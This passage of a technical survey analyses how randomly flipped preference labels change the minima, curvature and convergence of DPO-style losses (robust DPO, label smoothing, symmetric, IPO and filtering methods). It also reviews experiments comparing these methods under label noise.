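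The corrected logistic loss can be read as ordinary cross-entropy with labels outside the range 0 to 1. At ε = 0.2, it replaces a label of 1 with 1.33 and a label of 0 with −0.33. On average, these labels equal the clean preference probability, but no model can predict a probability of 1.33. For a single label of 1, the slope therefore approaches −ε/(1 − 2ε), here −0.33, instead of zero, and the loss falls without limit. After 1,000 steps of size 1, the gap exceeds 333, compared with about 7 under the plain logistic loss.

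Collecting several labels on the same pair can keep the corrected loss from falling without limit, but only if enough of them conflict. The loss has no lower bound if the share of labels favouring the first response is below the noise rate ε or above 1 − ε. On a clear-cut pair, the expected share favouring the better response is 1 − ε, so sampling error puts the actual share over the limit about half the time, however many labels there are. A similar condition applies to a linear reward, where moving in any direction in parameter space changes the reward gaps of the training pairs. If changes against the labels make up less than a share ε of the total size of these changes, the loss falls without limit in that direction. Separable data always have such a direction.

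The correction also makes the gradient noisier. It multiplies the distance between the two possible labels by 1/(1 − 2ε), so the part of the gradient's variance that comes from the labels grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 2.8 at a flip rate of 20% and 25 at 40%. Chowdhury and colleagues present the variance as bounded, but for the loss multiplied by 1 − 2ε. This scaling leaves the minimum in place and reduces the signal and the curvature along with the noise.

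They also argue that the correction speeds up training, because it pushes harder than DPO towards every recorded label and most labels are correct. This holds on average. On a clear-cut pair with 40% flips and no gap yet, the average slope is 0.5 in size with the correction, 0.1 with the logistic loss and 0.02 with smoothing at α = 0.4. The correction restores the average slope that clean labels would give, but it increases the variance.

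### Flips inside the likelihood

Another approach leaves the label alone and changes the model's prediction. If the model gives the recorded label a probability of σ(u) before flips, it gives it ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(u) after them. The negative log-likelihood is then

loss = −log(ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(u))

Chowdhury and colleagues derive label smoothing from this flip-aware likelihood. The negative logarithm of an average is at most the average of the negative logarithms, so smoothing with α = ε gives an upper bound on the flip-aware loss. The bound is loose for large gaps, which is why smoothing moves the minimum so far. At u = 4 and ε = 0.2, the smoothed loss is 0.82 and the flip-aware loss is 0.24.

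They reject both the flip-aware likelihood and label smoothing as biased, since neither equals the clean logistic loss on average. But a biased loss can still have the correct minimiser. Xu and colleagues prove that the flip-aware likelihood, given the right flip rate, has the same minimiser on flipped labels as the logistic loss has on clean ones. Label smoothing does not have this property.

To find the curvature, let c = log((1 − ε)/ε), the cap that flips put on fitted gaps under the logistic loss. The flip-aware loss can be rewritten as

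loss = log(1 + e^u) − log(1 + e^(u + c)) − log ε

which is the difference between two copies of one function, shifted by c. Its curvature is therefore

k(u) − k(u + c)

The curvature is negative whenever u is below −c/2. At ε = 0.2, the loss is concave once the model contradicts the label by a gap of more than 0.69. The largest curvature is 0.12 in absolute value, about half that of the logistic loss. It shrinks further as ε grows, so a higher flip rate makes this loss smoother, because the loss includes the flip rate as a parameter.

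At ε = 0.2 the loss is bounded between 0.22 and 1.61, so no single label can produce a large gradient over a wide range of u. The slope is at most 0.33 in size, and at u = −4 it is 0.05, compared with 0.98 for the logistic loss. The weight on a label rises with u up to u = −c/2 and then falls. Xu and colleagues describe it as rising with the model's confidence in the label, which is true only of the weight relative to DPO's.

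A weak pull from labels that contradict the model limits the harm from wrong labels, but it also slows correction when the model is wrong. If a model has a clear-cut pair in the wrong order by a gap of 4 and 20% of labels are flipped, the average push towards the right order is 0.038 per step, compared with 0.78 for the logistic loss. DPO starts with every gap at zero, so this matters mainly for pairs that the model gets wrong later because of features they share with other pairs.

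The expected loss for any one pair is not convex, but it still has a single minimum. When pairs share parameters, the sum of these losses can have several minima.

Under the flip-aware likelihood, the expected curvature at the minimum equals the information that a label carries about the true gap. Under the logistic loss, flips raise the curvature while reducing the information. The flip-aware likelihood therefore has a very flat minimum. At a true gap of 4 and a flip rate of 20%, its curvature is 0.0007, compared with 0.018 for the unbiased correction at the same point.

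For a single pair, the flat minimum does not reduce accuracy, because both losses are minimized at the gap where the predicted share of labels matches the observed share. When pairs share features, the two losses weight them differently, and the flip-aware likelihood uses the labels more efficiently when there are many of them, because it is the correct likelihood.

### Symmetric losses

A loss is symmetric if ℓ(u) + ℓ(−u) is a constant K. A flipped label then contributes K − ℓ(u), so the expected loss is

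(1 − ε)ℓ(u) + ε(K − ℓ(u)) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(u) + εK

If a loss is symmetric, meaning that ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is constant, flipping labels uniformly at a rate ε below 1/2 scales the expected loss by 1 − 2ε and adds a constant. The minima therefore stay in the same place for any model and any set of pairs, and the developer does not need to know ε. Nishimori and colleagues base their method, SymPO, on this property.

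Among the losses discussed here, symmetric ones come closest to supporting the idea that label noise smooths the landscape. A flip rate ε of 20% reduces the slope, the curvature and the smoothness constant by 40% each, so the condition number does not change. Multiplying the learning rate by 1/(1 − 2ε) restores the average training path exactly.

A symmetric loss satisfies ℓ(u) + ℓ(−u) = K, which nearly rules out convexity. If ℓ(u) is convex, so is ℓ(−u), and ℓ(u) = K − ℓ(−u) must then also be concave. Only a straight line is both, so the only convex symmetric loss is the unhinged loss, 1 − u, which has no curvature and no minimum. The sigmoid loss, σ(−u), is a common alternative. Its curvature is k(u)(2σ(u) − 1), which is negative whenever the model contradicts the label and never exceeds 0.096 in magnitude.

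Symmetric losses also discard the size of the gap. Let u now compare the first response with the second. The expected sigmoid loss on a pair is

(1 − p̃) + (2p̃ − 1)σ(−u)

If p̃, the share of labels favouring the first response, is above one half, the loss keeps falling as u grows, whether p̃ is 51% or 99%. In a model that can fit the pair freely, the minimum is therefore at infinity, and label flips do not move it as long as p̃ stays above one half.

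Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that symmetric losses recover the ranking of the rewards but not their magnitudes. The magnitudes can matter even when only the ranking is needed. In the earlier example with four responses, labellers compared A with B, C with D, and D with B, but almost never A with C. With clean labels, adding up the gaps fitted by the logistic loss shows that A is better than C. The sigmoid loss sends all three gaps to infinity, so their sizes can no longer be used to compare A with C.

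In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) arrive at the same loss by starting from Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. They want a reward model whose ranking agrees with human preferences by this measure, which they approximate with the loss 1 − tanh(su), where s sets the sensitivity. This loss equals 2σ(−2su), which is twice the sigmoid loss at a loss temperature of 1/(2s).

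They prove that flips do not move its minimiser even if the flip rate varies from pair to pair, as long as it stays below one half, but only in the limit of infinite s. Varying flip rates multiply each pair's loss by a different factor, which is harmless only if one reward function reaches the lowest possible loss on every pair. This can happen in the limit, where the loss counts misordered pairs, but the slope there is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot train the model.

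Their experiment in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 compares the two landscapes. The reward model had one free weight, on progress along the track, and the labels favoured faster laps. With cross-entropy, the weight settled at 0.5, where the gradients from the misordered pairs balanced those from the other pairs. With the tanh loss, it reached 7.0 because the misordered pairs contributed almost no gradient. The labels came from measured lap times, so the misordered pairs arose because a single weight could not fit every label, but flipped labels would affect the weight in the same way.

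Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, mix the two types of loss:

loss = 4a/(1 + a)² × [log(1 + e^(−u)) + aσ(−u)]

The factor in front keeps the largest slope at 1. Nishimori and colleagues use a = 14, following the original paper. With this value, the slope peaks near u = −0.14 and falls to 0.25 for strongly contradicted labels, so those labels keep some influence. The logistic part keeps the minimum finite when labels conflict, but the minimum no longer matches the true gap. When the true gap is 4, the minimum is at 6.7 with clean labels and at 3.7 with 20% of labels flipped.

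### The squared loss

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces the logistic loss by a squared one. In the form that Chowdhury and colleagues give, it is

loss = (u − ½)²

A squared loss on the reward gap has a curvature of 2 for every gap and label. For a linear reward, its condition number is therefore that of the feature-difference covariance. Under the logistic loss, large gaps multiply the condition number by cosh²(G/2τ). Because the squared loss has constant curvature, the same step size works throughout training, regardless of label flips.

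Averaging over the labels gives a minimum at

u = p̃ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p* − ½)

so flips multiply the target by 1 − 2ε. A linear reward trained with this loss is a least-squares fit, and its solution is proportional to the targets. Uniform flips therefore shrink every fitted gap by the same factor, even when pairs share features, and never change the ranking. A developer who knows ε can undo the shrinkage exactly by rescaling. The unbiased correction does this by moving the target for each label from ½ to ½/(1 − 2ε), and the loss stays bounded below.

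IPO's targets are probabilities minus one half, so they compress large reward gaps even when all the labels are clean. In the example with correctness and conciseness, the fitted weights without flips are 0.48 and 0.23, a ratio of 2.1 instead of the true 4. The model then scores the concise wrong answer 0.21 higher than the correct one. IPO does not assume the Bradley-Terry model, so it is not designed to recover Bradley-Terry rewards, but anyone who wants those rewards gets a distortion that is independent of the flip rate.

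Under IPO, the slope for a label that contradicts the model also has no upper limit, because it grows in proportion to the distance from the target. A wrong label on a pair with a gap of 4 has a slope of 9, compared with less than 1 under the logistic loss. Gaps that large are rare in IPO because the loss pulls them back towards ½, but they can occur in pairs that combine several features.

### From curvature to policy quality

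Chowdhury and colleagues connect the curvature of the corrected loss to the reward the trained policy earns. They assume a log-linear policy with d parameters, a bound B on the length of the parameter vector, and n labels that followed the Bradley-Terry model before some were flipped. The flip rate must be known, below one half and the same for every label. They also assume that the true reward is at most r_max and that the reference model's responses vary in every feature direction.

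The argument starts at the true parameters, where the average gradient would be zero if there were infinitely many labels. With n labels, sampling noise leaves a gradient of order β√(d/n). The loss multiplied by 1 − 2ε has a curvature of at least (1 − 2ε)β²m times the feature-difference covariance, where m is again the smallest value of k(u) that the limits on the policy allow. The minimum cannot lie much further away than the gradient divided by the curvature, so the parameter error, measured with that covariance, is of order

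1/(mβ(1 − 2ε)) × √(d/n)

A small parameter error means a small KL divergence between the trained policy and the best one, which limits the difference in reward. The shortfall in reward is at most r_max√(κ/2) times the parameter error, where κ is the condition number that compares the features of the trained policy with those of the reference model. If the sample covariance has a zero eigenvalue, the bound has an extra term that shrinks more slowly, as n^(−1/4).

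Without the bound on parameter length, the corrected loss often has no minimum for the theorem to describe.

Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that flipping labels at rate ε multiplies the number of labels needed by 1/(1 − 2ε)². This factor comes from comparing two upper bounds and can be far too low. At a flip rate of 20%, it is 2.8. The exact factor for a single pair is 2.9 when the true gap is 0.5, but 26 when the gap is 4.

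The argument extends to other choice models, such as Thurstone's, if the curvature of the negative log-likelihood has a positive lower bound. It does not cover the flip-aware likelihood or the sigmoid loss, whose curvature is negative over part of the range. For symmetric losses, Nishimori and colleagues derive the improvement over the reference model described earlier from classification calibration, the property that minimising the expected loss gives each gap the sign that most labels favour. Their result holds only in the limit of unlimited data.

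### Filtering and separate flip rates for each pair

A developer can also keep the same loss and remove suspicious labels. Liang and colleagues give every label a weight between 0 and 1, fix the sum of the weights, and minimise the weighted loss over both weights and parameters. They prove that the best weights are all 0 or 1, so the method amounts to dropping the labels with the highest losses. In practice it alternates between training and filtering. Neither step raises the objective, so its value converges, but not necessarily to the global minimum. The resulting loss at each parameter setting is the minimum over all possible selections of labels, and it is generally not convex even if the loss on each label is.

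Filtering by loss works only if wrong labels have higher losses than correct ones. Liang and colleagues calculate how close a DPO model must be to its optimum to guarantee this. If 30% of labels are flipped, and error-free labels would favour the better response in a pair 60% of the time, the model's probabilities must be within 4 percentage points of their optimal values.

The filter also cannot distinguish wrong labels from genuine disagreement over closely matched responses. Suppose all labels are clean and favour one response 60% of the time. Dropping the 20% of labels with the highest losses leaves a split of 75 to 25, and the fitted gap rises from the correct 0.41 to 1.10.

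Xu and colleagues instead estimate a flip rate for each pair and use it in the flip-aware likelihood. A logistic regression predicts the rate from the responses' lengths, their probabilities under the language model and their implicit rewards. If the estimated rate is one half, the label has no influence. Above one half, the gradient reverses and the model learns the opposite of the recorded label.

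The policy converges to the right target if the flip rates are right, and Xu and colleagues prove that the flip model converges geometrically if the policy already predicts the true preference probabilities. If the policy gives a label probability p and the flip model gives the pair a score z, the flip model's loss is −log(p + (1 − 2p)σ(z)). This has the same shape as the flip-aware likelihood, so it is not convex over its whole range unless p is 0 or 1, although Xu and colleagues describe fitting the flip model as convex logistic regression.

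Joint training could therefore reach the wrong explanation, including one in which most preferences are reversed and most labels flipped. Xu and colleagues reduce this risk by training the flip model first, early on, when the language model has learned general patterns but not yet individual errors. In their test with 20% of labels flipped, omitting this warm-up cut accuracy from 97–99% to 77–85%.

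### A wrong estimate of the flip rate

The unbiased correction and the flip-aware likelihood both need a flip rate, and an overestimate does more harm than an underestimate. If the developer assumes a rate of e, both losses fit the probability

(p̃ − e)/(1 − 2e)

For a pair with a true gap of 4 and a true flip rate of 20%, assuming a flip rate of 10% gives a fitted gap of 1.83, assuming 19% gives 3.36, and assuming 21% gives 6.6. At 22% the formula gives a probability above 1, so no finite gap minimizes the expected loss. As the gap grows, the loss falls without limit under the unbiased correction but levels off under the flip-aware likelihood.

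Using the correct average flip rate can fail in the same way if rates vary between pairs. Suppose a set of clear-cut pairs has a flip rate of 0% in one half and 40% in the other. If the model can fit each pair separately, the unbiased correction with the average rate of 20% has no minimum on the first half and a minimum at a gap of 0.69 on the second. A low estimate is therefore safer because it leaves some shrinkage but keeps the minimum finite. On Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, where the true rate is unknown, Chowdhury and colleagues tried assumed rates from 10% to 40%, and 10% worked best.

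### One pair under every loss

The table applies each loss to a pair with a true gap of 4 and a flip rate of 20%, so 79% of labels favour the better response. Corrections that need the flip rate use the true value. The curvature at the minimum is that of the expected loss, and the largest curvature is the largest absolute curvature of the loss for a single label. The pull is the absolute slope of the loss for one wrong label when the model ranks the pair correctly with u = 4.

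| Loss | Fitted gap | Curvature at the minimum | Largest curvature | Pull of a wrong label | Fitted gap with only one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.32 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.98 | infinite |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 1.39 |
| Unbiased correction | 4 | 0.018 | 0.25 | 1.32 | none (loss unbounded) |
| Flip-aware likelihood | 4 | 0.0007 | 0.12 | 0.05 | infinite |
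| Sigmoid | infinite | 0 | 0.10 | 0.02 | infinite |
| Logistic plus sigmoid, a = 14 | 3.72 | 0.050 | 0.38 | 0.31 | infinite |
| Squared (IPO) | 0.29 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 0.5 |

The two losses that recover the true gap have flatter minima than the logistic loss, so gradient descent converges more slowly on them. With exact gradients and a step size of 4, reducing the remaining error a hundredfold near the minimum takes about 4 steps with the logistic loss, 63 with the unbiased correction and 1,700 with the flip-aware likelihood. The logistic loss thus converges quickly under label flips because its target is wrong, and correcting the target removes this speed advantage.

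The last column is closer to a typical preference dataset, in which each pair has one label and a large model may fit every label. In this case, only label smoothing and the squared loss have a finite minimum. A pair's only label gives no evidence of whether it was flipped, so a model that fits a flipped label orders the pair incorrectly under every loss in the table.

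## What training runs with noisy labels show

In real training runs, thousands of pairs share features, and training usually stops long before the loss reaches its minimum. In these runs, accuracy and win rates tend to fall slowly at low flip rates and steeply as the flip rate approaches one half. Most experiments measure only the final model's performance, so they provide less evidence about curvature.

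### The first steps of training

Im and Li analyse DPO and related losses when training stops early, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. In their model, each prompt has one feature vector and the right answer is one of two tokens. The feature vectors cluster around two directions, one for each answer, and training changes only the output layer.

When training starts, every scaled gap is zero, so every label has the same weight. The first step moves the model along the difference between the average features of prompts labelled with one answer and the average features of prompts labelled with the other. Uniform flips multiply the expected difference by 1 − 2ε without changing its direction. Sampling error, of order √(log N/N) for N labels, can still change the direction, but only slightly unless ε is close to one half.

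Im and Li then limit how far the decision boundary can turn during the rest of training. It turns by at most an angle δ if the learning rate times the number of steps stays below

sin(δ) / (4β²D)

where D is the largest curvature of the loss in the scaled gap, which is 1/4 for DPO. The flip rate does not appear in this limit, just as it does not appear in the smoothness constant. If the clusters are tight and far apart, nearly all new prompts lie well away from the boundary, and the error rate is exponentially small in the number of features. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of labels required grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², the same factor as in the guarantee for robust DPO.

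The theorem's constants make its guarantee unusable in practice. If the angle between the two cluster directions is 2φ, the theorem requires cos φ to be below 1/5, so the directions must be at least 157 degrees apart. It also requires tan²φ to be at most log N, and the two conditions together imply more than 26 billion labels. In the paper's language-model test, the averages for the two answers appear to be only about 8 degrees apart on the better-separated dataset, if the paper's figures for separation and vector length refer to the same features.

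The result for flip rates near one half needs none of these conditions. Reversing every label produces a model with the opposite predictions, so the expected error rate at flip rate ε is one minus the expected error rate at 1 − ε. The expected error rate is therefore 50% at ε = ½, and its graph has no curvature there.

A majority vote illustrates how accuracy falls as the flip rate rises. If 25 labels bear on the same feature and the model follows the majority, it learns the right preference 98% of the time at a flip rate of 30%, 85% at 40% and 50% at 50%. With only five labels, the figures are 84%, 68% and 50%, so the decline starts earlier and is closer to a straight line.

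Im and Li found curves of this kind when they trained a linear model on simulated data with 512 features. They varied the number of labels, the tightness of the clusters and the flip rate, which ranged from 0 to 50%, and averaged 100 runs for each setting. Accuracy stayed high up to higher flip rates when there were more labels and tighter clusters.

They also fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B for two epochs on two of Anthropic's datasets of statements about model behaviour, one about a desire to remove safety precautions and the other about a willingness to make acausal trades. The features for the two answers were 3.6 times as far apart in the acausal-trade dataset. Accuracy on that dataset withstood more label noise with DPO, IPO (a squared loss) and SLiC (a hinge loss).

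The same trends appeared when the wrong labels came from a higher labeller temperature. Im and Li used a linear classifier as the true reward and raised the temperature until the desired share of labels was reversed. Reversing 20% of the labels required a temperature of 3.7 on the safety dataset and 20 on the acausal-trade dataset, where the true reward gaps were larger.

### Six losses at flip rates up to 30%

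In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared six methods on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a dataset of safety comparisons. They flipped a random share of the 26,874 training labels and trained Pythia-2.8B for one epoch with β = 0.1. The table first gives the win rate, which is the share of test prompts on which GPT-4.1 mini judged the model's response safer than the dataset's preferred one. It then gives the percentage of responses that a separate classifier, MD-Judge, labelled unsafe.

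| Method | No flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2 / 57.1 | 45.1 / 60.8 | 43.2 / 66.3 | 41.8 / 69.1 |
| Conservative DPO (label smoothing) | 45.3 / 60.3 | 44.4 / 66.2 | 43.9 / 67.0 | 42.7 / 71.3 |
| Robust DPO (unbiased correction) | 46.5 / 57.8 | 46.3 / 59.0 | 44.1 / 60.9 | 43.0 / 65.7 |
| IPO | 45.3 / 61.7 | 43.6 / 62.5 | 43.4 / 65.9 | 42.2 / 68.8 |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4 / 17.0 | 56.6 / 19.9 | 54.8 / 24.6 | 52.9 / 32.0 |
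| CompassDPO | 59.9 / 13.0 | 58.2 / 17.0 | 56.5 / 18.9 | 55.1 / 22.1 |

Before preference training, the model had a win rate of 40.2% and gave unsafe responses to 73.3% of prompts. With 2,989 test comparisons, each win rate has a standard error of about 0.9 points from sampling alone, so the small rise in DPO's win rate with 10% of labels flipped is probably due to chance, as are many of the differences among the first four methods. The unsafe percentages come from 798 prompts and have standard errors of up to 1.8 points.

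DPO's results roughly fit the prediction that flipping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies early progress by 1 − 2ε. Training on clean labels reduced unsafe responses by 16.2 points. With 10%, 20% and 30% of labels flipped, DPO achieved 77%, 43% and 26% of that reduction, compared with the predicted 80%, 60% and 40%. Robust DPO kept 92%, 80% and 49% of its own clean-label reduction at the same flip rates, which is consistent with its loss restoring some of the lost slope.

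The table also gives a rough test of how smoothing and flips combine. If conservative DPO used a smoothing parameter of 0.1, a common choice, then on clean labels it had the same expected loss as DPO with 10% flips. The two runs had win rates of 45.3% and 45.1%, and unsafe percentages of 60.3% and 60.8%. With 10% flips added, conservative DPO would have a combined rate of 18%, and its unsafe percentage was 66.2%, close to the 66.3% of DPO with 20% flips. These matches suggest that in a single epoch, flips worsened results mainly by changing the expected loss, and that the extra gradient randomness mattered little. The evidence is limited because several other methods also scored close to these values.

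Under the logistic loss, pairs with the highest losses have the most influence on training. Dr. DPO and CompassDPO both reduce that influence. CompassDPO does so by pulling the largest losses in each batch towards a threshold. After the first 30% of training, it also mixes the reversed label into the loss for the few pairs whose labels conflict most with the model's preferences.

Most of CompassDPO's advantage over DPO has little to do with the added flips. It beat DPO by 15.7 points of win rate on the original labels and by 13.3 points with 30% flips. With 30% flips, CompassDPO lost 4.8 points and DPO lost 2.4, but CompassDPO kept 76% of its gain over the untrained model while DPO kept 40%. Liu and colleagues measured safety, which a model can improve by refusing more requests. In a separate test on Llama-3.2-3B, CompassDPO refused harmless prompts more often than DPO did.

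Results from larger models suggest that a loss can score better for reasons other than handling noise. With no added label flips, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe responses to 26.6% of prompts after DPO, 6.6% after robust DPO and 37.9% after conservative DPO. Cleanlab flagged only 1.4% of this dataset family's labels as wrong, so errors in the original labels are unlikely to explain such large differences. A simpler explanation is that robust DPO keeps increasing the gap after DPO's slope has nearly vanished, while conservative DPO stops at a finite gap. On this task, a stronger push towards the safer response may help even when nearly all the labels are right.

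Liu and colleagues also found that DPO did worse with larger batches, which they attribute to conflicting signals within each batch. But at a fixed number of epochs, larger batches mean fewer steps. If the learning rate stayed the same, DPO may instead have made less progress.

### A third of the labels against the reward

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026) tests labeller temperature at a larger scale. The study used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true reward and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. The data contained 300 pairs of responses for each of 1,000 prompts. In the noisy runs, the labels followed the Bradley-Terry model at a temperature of 1, which produced the 33.6% contradictory labels mentioned earlier.

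These labels follow the noise model behind the logistic loss, so the loss still has its minimum at the true gap. The experiment therefore does not test what happens when flipped labels move the minimum.

The trained models chose the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and the 70-billion-parameter model scored the choices. The highest average score grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of training comparisons. For models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, this curve explained about 99% of the variation without label noise and 95–96% with it. The 97–99% in the paper's abstract matches only the noiseless runs. With noisy labels, the smaller model's scores fit log M slightly better than √(log M), but the difference was not statistically significant.

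A good fit to the √(log M) law does not show that the noise did little harm. If noise made each label only a tenth as useful, then under this law the model trained on 300,000 comparisons would lose about a third of its improvement over the one trained on 600, but the points would still lie close to a √(log M) curve.

The design also ties the amount of data to the length of training. Each model makes one pass through its data, with 600 comparisons per update, so the smallest dataset gives one update and the largest gives 500. A higher score with more data could come from the extra information, the extra updates, or both. At the start of training, contradictory labels cut the average slope towards the better response to about a third of its noiseless value, so slower optimisation could explain part of any drop in score.

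### Earlier experiments

In 2024, Gao and colleagues reported that raising the noise rate by 10 percentage points could lower the win rate by 30 percentage points. They used DPO to train the 770-million-parameter T5-Large on summaries and dialogues. They used an 11-billion-parameter reward model both to determine the true preferences and to judge the trained model against the model it started from.

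The steep loss occurred only above 40% noise. Below 30%, adding ten points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points, and DPO still improved the model when 45% of the labels were wrong. The accuracy of a majority vote over 25 labels drops similarly, by 35 points between flip rates of 40% and 50%. Im and Li's later analysis explains this pattern, so the thirty-point figure is best read as describing what happens when labels are nearly random.

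At the same noise rate, uniform flips, labeller temperature and Gaussian errors did similar harm. The theory predicts this when most gaps are small, as they probably were here because both responses came from the same model. Gao and colleagues also tried larger values of β, but these did not reduce the harm and sometimes increased it. A larger β limits how far the policy moves but does not distinguish wrong labels from correct ones.

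The three kinds of noise did differ when Gao and colleagues filtered the data. They kept only pairs in which one response had at least an 80% chance of winning under the true reward, which removed more than half the data. Filtering helped with temperature and Gaussian noise, whose errors fall mostly on pairs with similar true rewards, but not with uniform flips. Developers do not have the true reward, so they would have to estimate these probabilities.

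Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, studied the labels already in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They trained ten reward models on the same data in different orders and averaged the fitted gaps. The average gap contradicted the label on about a quarter of the training pairs, so the models had not memorised every training label. GPT-4 agreed with only 16% of the labels on the 500 validation pairs where the average gap contradicted the label most strongly, and with 96% on the 500 where it supported the label most strongly.

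Wang and colleagues then trained a reward model on only the 10% of the data with the largest average gaps. Its training loss quickly approached zero while its validation loss rose. With soft labels, the training loss stayed above zero and the model performed significantly better. Soft labels themselves raise the training loss, so only the better validation performance is evidence that limiting the gaps helped.

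Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO on film-review sentiment and on Anthropic's dialogue data, and reported that it withstood noise better than DPO and conservative DPO. Liu and colleagues' comparison on Pythia-2.8B supports that ranking, but robust DPO's win rate is at most 2.3 points higher than DPO's, and both methods perform far worse than the newer ones. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) gained little from label smoothing in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning simulated robot tasks from comparisons. A small gain is unsurprising where memorisation is not the main problem, because smoothing does not change the order of a pair that the model can fit freely.

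### Where the results conflict

Soft labels helped Wang and colleagues' reward model, while conservative DPO did worse than ordinary DPO on the larger language models. The difference could be due to how long each model trained relative to the difficulty of its data. The reward model had fitted its easy pairs almost perfectly, so limiting the reward gaps prevented overconfidence. The DPO runs lasted one epoch at a low learning rate, and smoothing may have slowed useful progress. Testing this explanation would require training with both methods on the same data for several lengths of time.

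Model size also has less effect than the theory of memorisation might suggest. Im and Li found that Llama-3.1-8B was more robust than Llama-3.2-3B, even though a larger model can fit more wrong labels. The larger model separated the two answers more clearly in its features, and two epochs may have been too short for it to memorise many errors. In the scaling study, where training was also short at one pass, the noisy runs fitted the predicted curve no worse with 1.7 billion parameters than with 0.6 billion.

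Longer training may reverse this advantage. When Liu and colleagues ran DPO for three epochs, a small share of pairs came to account for most of the gradient, while validation accuracy stalled or fell. This is expected once the model has fitted most pairs and the remaining gradient comes from pairs it still ranks opposite to their labels. Those pairs may be mislabeled or just difficult, and the experiment did not distinguish between the two.

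### Why these results do not isolate curvature

These experiments report accuracy, win rates or rewards after a fixed amount of training. They do not report the Hessian or the number of steps needed to come within a given distance of the minimum. Even if the largest curvature is unchanged, a model trained on noisier labels could score lower because the minimum of its loss has moved, because its gradient is weaker or more variable, or because it has memorised labelling errors.

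Even the number of steps would be hard to interpret, because runs with different flip rates approach different minima. Keeping the minimum the same requires a different comparison.

One option is to compare a run on clean labels with a smoothing parameter of 0.2 to an ordinary DPO run with 20% of the labels flipped. Both runs have the same expected loss at any given model weights, and therefore the same expected curvature. Any systematic difference between them must come from the randomness of the labels, including the model's ability to memorise them.

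A symmetric loss provides another control. Label flips do not move its minimum, and with plain gradient descent, dividing the learning rate by 1 − 2ε restores the average training path. If the noisy run still does worse after this correction, the cause cannot be a shifted minimum or a weaker average gradient.
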